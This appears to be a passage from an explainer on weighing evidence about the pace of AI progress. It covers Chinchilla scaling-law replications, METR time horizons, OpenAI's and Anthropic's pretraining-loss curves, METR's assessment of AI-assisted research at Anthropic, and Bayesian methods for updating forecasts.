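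They reached the conclusion by three methods. One of them fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so for a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either N or D would reduce it equally. The best model size therefore grows in proportion to the amount of computation raised to the power a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

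Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked this fit without access to the original data. They read the position and color of each point from a chart in the original paper, converted the colors into losses, and fitted the formula to 240 training runs. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the Chinchilla model. The new fit gave about 20, which agrees with all three.

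The original error bars were also too narrow. Hoffmann's team reported an interval for *a* of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.513, with an interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that the published precision would have required roughly 600,000 training runs.

One of the original paper's lead authors later explained the mistake. The fitting software stops searching for better values once the improvements become very small. The team had averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped too early. This also happened in every round of the bootstrap, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked precise as a result.

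Writing new code for the same data exposed the mistake, which rerunning the original code or adding more bootstrap rounds would have reproduced. Readers of the original paper also had a warning, because one of its three methods disagreed with the others by a factor of more than three.

The main conclusion held up. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from a figure in the original paper and again found *a* to be about 0.50. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the reported model sizes differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by the models' dimensions, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes were used. Multiplying every model's size by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across computing budgets.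 When the researchers introduced errors that varied with model size, the ratio drifted as budgets grew.

But all these checks used the same training runs. Other groups provided more independent support by training their own models, and they also found that parameters and text should grow at roughly the same rate. One of them found that the best ratio depended on the quality of the text.

Agreement between the original paper's methods was weaker support than it seemed. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that one of the two methods that pointed to 20 tokens per parameter is biased even on noise-free artificial data. When they applied it to published data for Meta's Llama 3, it underestimated the best model size, an error equivalent to 6.5% of the training budget.

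People who relied on the detailed fit had more serious problems. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used it to recommend smaller models and more passes through the same text when text is scarce. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) refitted the underlying formula, and the new fit favored larger models instead.

A curve that fits the data well can still be a poor basis for long-range forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four sets of scaling data, including the one reconstructed from the Chinchilla paper. They found curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard one and extended them to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. Depending on the data set, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power they implied for the same loss. Replication therefore supports the Chinchilla rule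 about proportions much more strongly than it supports precise predictions from the Chinchilla formula.

### How many independent sources there are

When several findings agree, the number of separate sources behind them matters more than the number of findings. In Costa's audit of the public record, 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative events (73.2%) came from METR's time horizon program. The record includes METR measurements for 26 models, so the 52 events may be two horizons for each model, at 50% and 80% success. If so, each model's two entries come from the same fitted curve.

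Costa measured the concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each source's share. METR's share contributes 0.732², or 0.536, and the other sources together add about 0.006, for a total of 0.542. Dividing 1 by that total gives the equivalent number of equal-sized sources, which is 1.85. So although the record lists 16 sources, it is more concentrated than one split evenly between two.

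The figure covers only the record Costa assembled, which is not a random sample of AI evaluations. The index also treats differently named sources as separate, even if they use the same tasks. The design effect, which corrects for similar tasks within a benchmark, can also correct for related findings, with ρ as the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, five findings are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of further findings can raise the total above two. Nobody knows the true value of ρ, but a reader can roughly estimate it by listing what the findings share, such as tasks, human timings, scaffolds, fitting code or staff. Two reports that differ only in their fitting code should count as little more than one.

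METR's change of task suite shows how hard it is to link two sets of measurements. Costa's slope of 1.206 between versions 1.0 and 1.1 came from seven models. Leaving out any one model gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single model was responsible for the difference from 1. But a comparison of seven models has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models measured on both versions, if they were as spread out and noisy as the original seven. Evaluators could make such comparisons much easier by running more old models on each new suite.

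### When two measures agree

The strongest apparent confirmation of METR's time horizons comes from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues fit a straight line between capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with published horizons, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation in the log horizons (R² = 0.85). Individual benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a published horizon.

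This is good evidence that the two measures rank models similarly, but weaker evidence that either one measures the pace of progress correctly. Any two quantities that rise over time tend to be correlated, and models from 2025 beat models from 2023 on nearly everything. A harder test would remove the trend from both measures and check whether the models that are unusually strong for their date on one are also unusually strong on the other. A new comparison would also have to exclude METR's horizons from the ECI, because they are now among its inputs.

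Both measures also show an apparent speed-up in progress in 2024, but a shared artefact in the tests could have produced it in both. Differences between models can be larger on longer tasks than on very short tasks. Raising a model's reliability from 98% to 99% per step hardly matters on a one-step task, but it raises the success rate on a 50-step task from 36% to 61%. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the best models moved from the first set to the second around 2024, steady improvement could have looked like an acceleration.

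Something similar could have happened to the ECI if its newer benchmarks, many of them in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, separate recent models more sharply than its older benchmarks did. The index gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for this, but fully only if scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve.

In an early check, METR left out the seconds-long tasks and used only recent models. This changed the growth rate by no more than 11%, so joining the two sets of tasks did not distort the trend much at that stage. Epoch AI found the acceleration on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule one out.

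Results from weaker models could help show whether the tests or better training methods caused the bend. If the tests caused it, weaker models should show the same bend later, when they reach the same level of difficulty. If better training methods caused it, each developer's models should start improving faster when that developer adopted those methods, whatever their scores were at the time. Until someone checks this, the two bends count as somewhere between one piece of evidence and two.

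## Which explanations fit an apparent change of pace

A reported acceleration tends to rest on little evidence because the new pace has only a short history. Its cause is even harder to establish. OpenAI's pretraining-loss record and METR's assessment of Anthropic, both from November 2026, show these difficulties.

### Choosing a break date after seeing the data

To test for a trend break, an analyst fits one straight line to the whole series, then two lines that meet at some date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst asks whether the improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameters. If the analyst chose the date beforehand, perhaps because a new training method arrived then, a standard statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce such an improvement. More often, the analyst looks at the chart first, or has a program try every date, and keeps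 the date with the sharpest bend.

Searching many dates for a break raises the chance of finding one in noise. If noise alone passes the test 5% of the time at any one date, then across ten independent dates at least one would pass about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A fair test runs the same search on thousands of simulated series, each drawn from a single straight line with realistic scatter, and counts how often the best break is as strong as the one in the actual data.

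In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI used a simpler safeguard for one of its fits, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a fit for every parameter it uses:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of parameters. The fit with the lowest BIC wins. With 13 points, a bend at a date fixed in advance adds one parameter and wins if it cuts the squared error by 18%. If the date is also fitted, the bend adds two parameters and must cut the squared error by 33%.

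Epoch AI also tested its curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, predicted how the later models would perform, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve bent to follow two or three models that scored well by chance will usually predict later ones poorly.

Few data points after a break in a trend are a reason for caution, but the break can still be real. METR's early suggestion that time horizons had started growing faster in 2024 rested on only six models. *METR Time Horizons* calls this suggestion "pretty speculative" but reports that later models confirmed it.

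### A jump that looks like a faster rate

Suppose a developer's models gain 10 points a year on some index. The developer then moves to a larger kind of model, which adds 5 points once, and progress continues at 10 points a year. Six months after the jump, the index has risen by 10 points, which looks like 20 a year, double the old rate. The apparent rate falls to 15 after a year and 12.5 after two. The first headlines appear when the apparent acceleration is largest, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

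Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so the fit turns it into a steeper slope. Letting the second line start higher or lower than the first one ended fixes this. When Epoch AI did so, it found that reasoning models both started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any one measure, so the study could not determine the new rate precisely.

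Distinguishing a one-time jump from a new rate of progress requires several models of the new kind. The new rate is the growth among those models, excluding the step from the last old model to the first new one. In spring 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and then the much stronger Claude Mythos within a few months, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration led by Anthropic was possible but that it was too early to tell. With only one Mythos model, nobody could have distinguished a jump from a new rate.

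### OpenAI's loss record

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked its pretraining loss privately since at least 2019 and has tested every model since GPT-3.5 on internal code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Models began solving open mathematics problems when the loss fell to about 0.76.

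Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Between February and November, the steeper line fell by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

That steeper line depends on at most six of the 13 models, all from a period of about nine months. At least seven came before the break: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, which would be expected if OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model. If some of the newer models also share a base, the new rate is based on fewer than six training runs.

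The ratio is also fragile because it divides by a very small number. An earlier rate of 0.030 would make the speed-up about fivefold, and 0.015 would make it tenfold. METR's own range is roughly fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole break. GPT-4.5, the clearest exception in the years before the break, had a loss about 0.026 lower than o3's. The fall since February is more than four times as large. The date and the ratio are uncertain, but the loss clearly started falling faster.

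Progress before 2026 was uneven, though. As Mowshowitz observed, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though they were almost three years apart. Most of the earlier fall therefore happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after which the loss barely changed, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. An explanation of the steep fall that followed should also account for this flat period.

"Seven times faster" also doesn't mean that research became seven times as productive. No model can predict code perfectly, so some loss will always remain, and only the loss above that floor can be reduced. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removes almost half of the reducible loss if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.2. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki's post lists the unknown floor as one of four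 difficulties with the measure.

### What could have produced the bend

The most consequential explanation is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Agents that write code and run experiments could help researchers find better training methods sooner, and better methods lower the loss. If this explanation is right, other developers with comparable agents should speed up at around the same time, each new model should need less computing power to reach a given loss, and the pace should keep rising as the agents improve. The timing fits this explanation somewhat poorly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If AI had already caused most of a sevenfold speed-up, one would expect him to say that the burst had already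 happened.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed a more ordinary cause, a delayed scale-up. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of computing power kept growing. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply the improvements and the extra computing power in a few quick steps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw did not claim that this was certainly right, but considered it the hypothesis to beat and thought METR had made a mistake by leaving it out.

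A rough calculation shows that a delay could account for much of the fall. GPT-4.5 appeared a little over two years after GPT-3.5 reached the public through ChatGPT, and its loss of 0.876 implies a fall of about 0.05 a year between the two. At that pace, the loss would be about 0.79 in November 2026, when OpenAI had already reached 0.76. A return to this trend would account for roughly 0.11 of the 0.14 drop from the plateau near 0.90. At the old average rate, two years of backlog plus nine months of new progress would lower the loss by only 0.06, about half of what happened, but that average is a poor guide to normal progress because it includes the years when the scale-up was failing. A trend drawn through two chosen models is weak evidence, and GPT-4.5 was unusually large, so the calculation shows only that a delay could explain enough of the fall to matter.

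If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and developers that never stalled should show little or no break. OpenAI's training runs should also have grown abruptly around the time of Spud. The newest internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, is a small test of the first prediction. Mowshowitz reports a further gap between it and GPT-6.2, so the fall had not stopped by November. This is mild evidence against gw's explanation if the backlog is already used up, but gw expected several scale-ups, and they might not be finished.

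The bend could also be an artefact of the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worried about this, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out code to test on. Mowshowitz thought an artefact was possible but doubtful. A small test set affects every model, so most of its error moves the whole line up or down without bending it. The test code would produce a bend only if it suited the newest models in particular, for instance because they had trained on more code like it.

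A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, could also have distorted the record. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and whether the published figures correct for that is unclear. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer pieces, each piece carries more information and the loss per piece rises by about 5%. A true improvement from 0.905 to 0.86 would then show up as no change. Correcting for this would steepen the early line and reduce the speed-up to around fourfold. But because the switch happened in 2024, it could not have caused the fall in 2026, though it could have exaggerated the flat stretch.

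The artefact explanation is the easiest to test. OpenAI could report the loss per character of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and measure the same 13 models on a second set of unseen text. If the bend shrank sharply in either test, the problem would be in the measurement.

### A second company's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. Its loss levels are not comparable with OpenAI's, but comparing each curve's recent slope with its own earlier slope is fairer because the units cancel out.

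Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The end of Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a sharp drop for the November model. A drop at the last model may be a jump, a faster rate or a lucky run, and only results from the next few models can show which.

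Another company, with different models and a different test set, found a change in the same direction, which counts against the change being purely an artefact. The two results are not fully independent, because both companies test on their own code, which AI may increasingly be writing in a style that AI can easily predict.

A delayed scale-up at OpenAI fits Anthropic's curve fairly well. A developer without a long plateau should have less catching up to do, and Anthropic's break is weaker. But the delay cannot explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster at all. AI-assisted research could explain that, since it should affect both companies. It would not easily explain the full difference between them unless AI had helped OpenAI far more than Anthropic, and no published evidence suggests that it did.

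On the same day, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and that many, including some that advanced the frontier, used far less. Anthropic evidently did not need enormous training runs for its gains. But the figure is only an upper limit and doesn't show how fast Anthropic's computing budget was growing.

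### Why capability indices show no matching break

If pretraining had improved so much faster since February, one might expect the trend in capability test scores to change too. In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich wrote that neither the ECI nor METR's Capability Index (MCI) showed a break in trend at the corresponding time. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports, and this one offers a hypothesis, which Techkoll summarizes.

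Models differ in the knowledge they contain before they start answering and in how well they use a long answer. Reinforcement learning can make a reasoning model much better at using long answers while hardly changing its loss. Both indices let models write at length, so their scores depend on both knowledge and the use of long answers, while the loss reflects only knowledge.

The older models show how much the two can differ. This table combines the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

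| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

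Suppose an index used to rise 15 points a year, 3 from better pretraining and 12 from better use of long answers. If pretraining now contributes 10 points and the use of long answers only 5, the index still rises 15 points a year even though the loss shows a sharp break. METR's hypothesis can therefore explain both records, but in this example only if one source of progress slows just as the other speeds up.

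The mismatch is large. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.12 fall in loss since February should have added about 40 points by itself. Two models are too few to establish a rate, and the benefit of a lower loss may shrink or grow as loss falls, but an effect anywhere near that size should have been hard to miss.

One way to test the hypothesis is to rerun the same models with a strict limit on how much they may write. If METR is right, scores under the limit should follow the loss much more closely and bend in early 2026. If they don't, the loss record is more likely to contain an artefact, or the tests may be hiding the break. dprkay suggested that such indices may tend to produce straight lines because people build new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

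For now, the explanation that fits best is a delayed scale-up at OpenAI on top of a smaller speed-up that Anthropic shared. The measurement may have exaggerated the contrast between the flat years and 2026. How much of the shared speed-up came from AI-assisted research is unknown. Citing the sevenfold figure as the amount by which AI has accelerated AI research attributes all of it to AI assistance, the one explanation that the loss record can't isolate.

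### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to much more evidence at Anthropic than a single published curve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

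Anthropic's models gained AECI points an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis could lower the estimate more than sampling error could. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. It offered two possible reasons: earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate their later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

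METR's broader estimate of a doubling was a judgment based on all the evidence, and METR said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, but coverage soon dropped that limit. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which readers could easily take to cover everything the models do.

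METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace and other factors added 0.2. If the pace rose only 1.3-fold, AI added 0.24 times the old pace, and if it tripled, AI added 1.6 times. AI's plausible contribution therefore varies almost sevenfold, even if the 80% is correct.

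METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The 80% therefore mostly reflects people working faster with AI's help.

A jump at Mythos may account for part of the measured rise, but METR's assessment argues against a jump as the only explanation. In dprkay's refits with such a jump, the later slope is still 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it starts ten weeks after the jump to give researchers time to make use of the stronger model. Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor.

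### Did reinforcement learning simply arrive later?

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with later comments on METR's report, offered a rival explanation. When the best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, the acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. The frontier did not speed up twice and reach four times its original rate. Each company sped up once, and each in turn held the lead.

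Most people attribute OpenAI's earlier break in trend to large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's break should need a different explanation, since Anthropic could have adopted the same training method later. The argument is persuasive because the two breaks look alike and nobody attributed the first to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it.

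If this explanation is right, Anthropic's models should keep improving at a steady new rate. The gains should be largest on tasks that a program can check, and pretraining loss should be barely affected. If the cause is instead AI-assisted research, pretraining should also improve faster, and the acceleration should continue as the assistants improve.

Anthropic's loss curve modestly favors AI-assisted research over a late start on reinforcement learning as the explanation. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so starting it late could not have made the loss fall faster in 2026. The Sonnet models' scores also fit this rival explanation poorly, because they rose by 10 points at nearly constant loss between mid-2024 and early 2025. That suggests Anthropic was already gaining a good deal from training after pretraining, well before the supposed late start. Still, much more reinforcement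 learning in late 2025 could explain part of the break, and it would fit METR's statement that non-AI factors contributed at that time.

The finding can still matter if AI is not the cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if progress really doubled without much help from AI, research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up significantly. The cause matters most for predicting what happens next, because a one-time gain from a new method eventually stops adding to progress, while help from AI could keep growing.

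### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's strongest grounds for the 80% are not public because Anthropic redacted them. METR could only list the kinds of material involved, such as intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it doesn't necessarily include a decisive result.

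Redacted evidence is best treated as testimony, whose value depends on what the witness could see, whether the witness has been reliable, and what the witness stands to gain or lose. METR's access was broad, but Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it did not include unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment apart from free use of AI models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing redactions could lead to it losing access in future.

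METR's record supports its independence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It judged the evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low, but agreed with that conclusion after looking at other evidence. A reviewer that only wanted to please or only wanted to criticize would not have reached both judgments.

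In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company's private version put the central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "About two" would have told readers more than "less than two", though the latter was accurate. The wording also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, since METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). When a company has an interest in which side of a threshold a number falls on, the number and its error bar deserve more attention than the company's description.

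A company has mixed incentives to report fast progress, which may attract customers and investors but can also alarm regulators. OpenAI released its loss record to support a proposal for common limits, and this gave its competitors a clearer view of its position. The measure is older than the break in the trend, which suggests that OpenAI didn't choose it to make a striking chart. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff who were already describing loss on the internal codebase as their best held-out test when they discussed that model. OpenAI still chose when to publish, and a company is more likely to release a record when it supports a point the company wants to make.

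Later points in the series may deserve less trust than the existing ones. If companies agree to limit how low their models' loss can go, they will have a reason to make it look high. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so is worse at predicting ordinary text. Each company would also be measuring its own loss on private code.

METR published the chart of AECI scores, so outsiders can check the acceleration, but the attribution to AI depends mostly on METR's word. Someone who trusts METR can reasonably consider AI the leading explanation. A decision that depends on AI having caused 80% of the speed-up rather than 40% needs evidence that nobody outside the two organizations has seen.

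### Predictions to check in the next case

An apparent change of pace that comes with an explanation is easier to judge once you have written down what each competing explanation predicts, preferably before the next model comes out. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

| Explanation | If it is right, expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with a break date chosen afterwards | Invented histories with no break often produce an equally sharp one, and the next models return to the old line | Several new models, absent from the original fit, stay on the new line |
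| One-off jump | The apparent rate falls as the record gets longer | Models released after the jump improve faster among themselves than the older ones did |
| AI-assisted research | Developers with similar AI tools speed up at similar times, less compute achieves the same result, and the pace keeps rising | The speed-up came before capable AI tools, or only one of several developers using them sped up |
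| Delayed scale-up | A flat stretch comes first, training runs grow abruptly, and progress slows after catching up | Developers that never stalled show an equally large break |
| A new training method | Each developer speeds up once, soon after adopting it, mostly on tasks the method suits | Measures that the method cannot affect speed up just as much |
| More staff or computing power | Hiring or compute growth sped up shortly before the break | Both kept growing at their old rates |
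| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks on a second test set or in different units, and weaker models bend later, at the same level of difficulty | Independent teams with different tests find a break of similar size |

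## How far to move a forecast

Bayes' rule connects the strength of a piece of evidence to the change it justifies. A forecaster starts with odds on a hypothesis and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Evidence that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and should not move the forecast, however impressive it looks.

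Suppose time horizons either still double 2.0 times a year or now double 3.3 times a year. A new study estimates 3.3, with a standard error of 0.4. (The example is invented, though 3.3 doublings a year matches the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November update.) If errors follow a bell curve and the standard error accounts for every source of error, this result is about 200 times as probable under the faster pace as under the slower one. Someone who gave the faster pace a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should now give it 98%.

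If flaws that the standard error doesn't capture raise the total error to about 0.9, the likelihood ratio drops to just under 3, and the same person should go from 20% to 42%. Even that ratio is generous, because the faster hypothesis matches the result exactly.

### Averaging the old estimate and the new one

A growth rate can take any value, so comparing two hypotheses is usually too crude. A forecaster can instead describe the old estimate, or prior, as a bell curve with a center and a standard deviation (SD), and average it with the new result. Each gets a weight equal to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its SD or standard error (SE):

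new estimate = (prior/SD² + result/SE²) ÷ (1/SD² + 1/SE²)

For example, a prior of 2.0 doublings a year with an SD of 0.5 implies about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 1.5 and 2.5. Its precision is 1/0.25, or 4. The study's precision is 1/0.16, or 6.25. The new estimate is (4 × 2.0 + 6.25 × 3.3)/10.25, or 2.79 doublings a year, with 61% of the weight on the study.

We can now add an SD of 0.8 for errors in the analysis and the choice of tasks that nobody has tested for. The variances of independent errors add, so the study's variance becomes 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 and its precision falls to 1.25. The estimate is then (4 × 2.0 + 1.25 × 3.3)/5.25, or 2.31, and the study's weight is 24%.

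| Estimate | Doublings a year | SD | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 months | 4.0-fold |
| Study alone | 3.3 | 0.4 | 3.6 months | 9.8-fold |
| Update at face value | 2.79 | 0.31 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Update with added error | 2.31 | 0.44 | 5.2 months | 5.0-fold |

The two updates look similar as doubling times, but growth compounds. After two years they imply 48-fold and 25-fold growth.

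The prior matters as much as the discount. Someone who already believed that the pace rose in 2024 might start from 3.0 doublings a year, and the cautious update would raise that estimate only to 3.07. Two people can therefore react very differently to the same study without either making a mistake.

### Choosing the added error

The earlier checks help to estimate the added error, once each possible fault is expressed in doublings a year. For example, METR's rough correction for noise in task lengths shortens the best models' time horizons by about 30%, or half a doubling. If the correction applies to the newest model but not to the model from a year earlier, the growth rate falls by about 0.5 doublings a year.

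METR's change of test suite gives a rough guide to how much the choice of tasks matters. The change shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raised the rate by about 0.6 doublings a year. Treating 0.5 and 0.6 as SDs of independent errors gives √(0.5² + 0.6²), or 0.78, close to the 0.8 in the example. One observed shift is a weak basis for an SD, so other values are worth trying. Cutting the added error to 0.4 gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, and raising it to 1.6 gives 5.7 months.

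The right amount also depends on what is being forecast. The new suite still consisted mostly of software tasks, so 0.6 is too little for a forecast about work that only people can judge, where the gap between benchmark results and actual performance may be growing. A forecast of METR's next chart needs no allowance for that gap.

Some faults bias a result in a known direction. Noise in task lengths probably makes the newest horizons too long, so it makes sense to lower the result first and then add error for the remaining uncertainty. Only adding error would assume that the noise was as likely to have slowed the measured growth as to have sped it up. Lowering the result from 3.3 to 2.8 doublings a year and adding error with an SD of 0.7 gives a forecast of 2.22 doublings a year, or one every 5.4 months.

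### When the result may be an artefact

A larger error bar works well for representing many modest faults but poorly for one fault that would make the result worthless, such as a scoring bug. To account for a possible fault of that kind, a forecaster can make one forecast assuming the study is sound and another assuming it is worthless, then average the two, weighted by the probability of each case.

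Suppose there is a 30% chance that the result is an artefact, in which case the prior stands, and a 70% chance that the study can be taken at face value. The average forecast, weighted by these chances, is 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 2.79, or 2.55 doublings a year. The standard deviation is 0.52, slightly more than before the study, because the forecast now has to cover both possibilities.

The mixture gives an 18% chance of more than three doublings a year, or more than eightfold growth. The single bell curve with added error gives 6%, and the prior gave 2%. That difference matters to anyone preparing for very fast progress, even though the averages are fairly close.

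A surprising result should also raise the probability that the result is an artefact. Suppose the forecaster gave a 15% chance of a serious fault before seeing the result, and expected a faulty study's estimates to vary widely around the old rate, with an SD of 1.5. A result as high as 3.3 is then 2.3 times as probable from a faulty study as from a sound one, so the chance of a fault rises to 29%.

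A flaw in a striking study removes a reason to change the old estimate, but it isn't evidence that the old estimate was right, as people who find such a flaw often conclude. Even if the study turns out to be worthless, the forecaster is back at 2.0 with an SD of 0.5, which still leaves a 50% chance that the true rate is higher than 2.0. Doubt about a study should widen the forecast compared with taking the study at face value.

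The averaging formula can hide a conflict between the study and the prior, because it always produces a narrower estimate than the prior, even when the two disagree. At face value, the gap between the prior's 2.0 and the study's 3.3 is about twice what the two error bars would typically produce, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Either the study's error bar or the prior's could be too narrow. Widening the prior's SD from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the cautious estimate from 2.31 to 2.58.

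### Counting shared evidence once

Suppose a second study also finds 3.3, with errors of the same size. If the two studies were independent, the cautious estimate would rise from 2.31 to 2.50. But if they use the same tasks and human timings, they share the added error of 0.8, and averaging them reduces only the sampling error. The estimate would then rise only to 2.34, and no number of such studies could raise it above 2.37.

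METR's two task suites, for example, overlap. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73, so 155 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 came from version 1.0, some in revised form. A forecaster whose prior came from the first suite has already used much of the evidence in the second.

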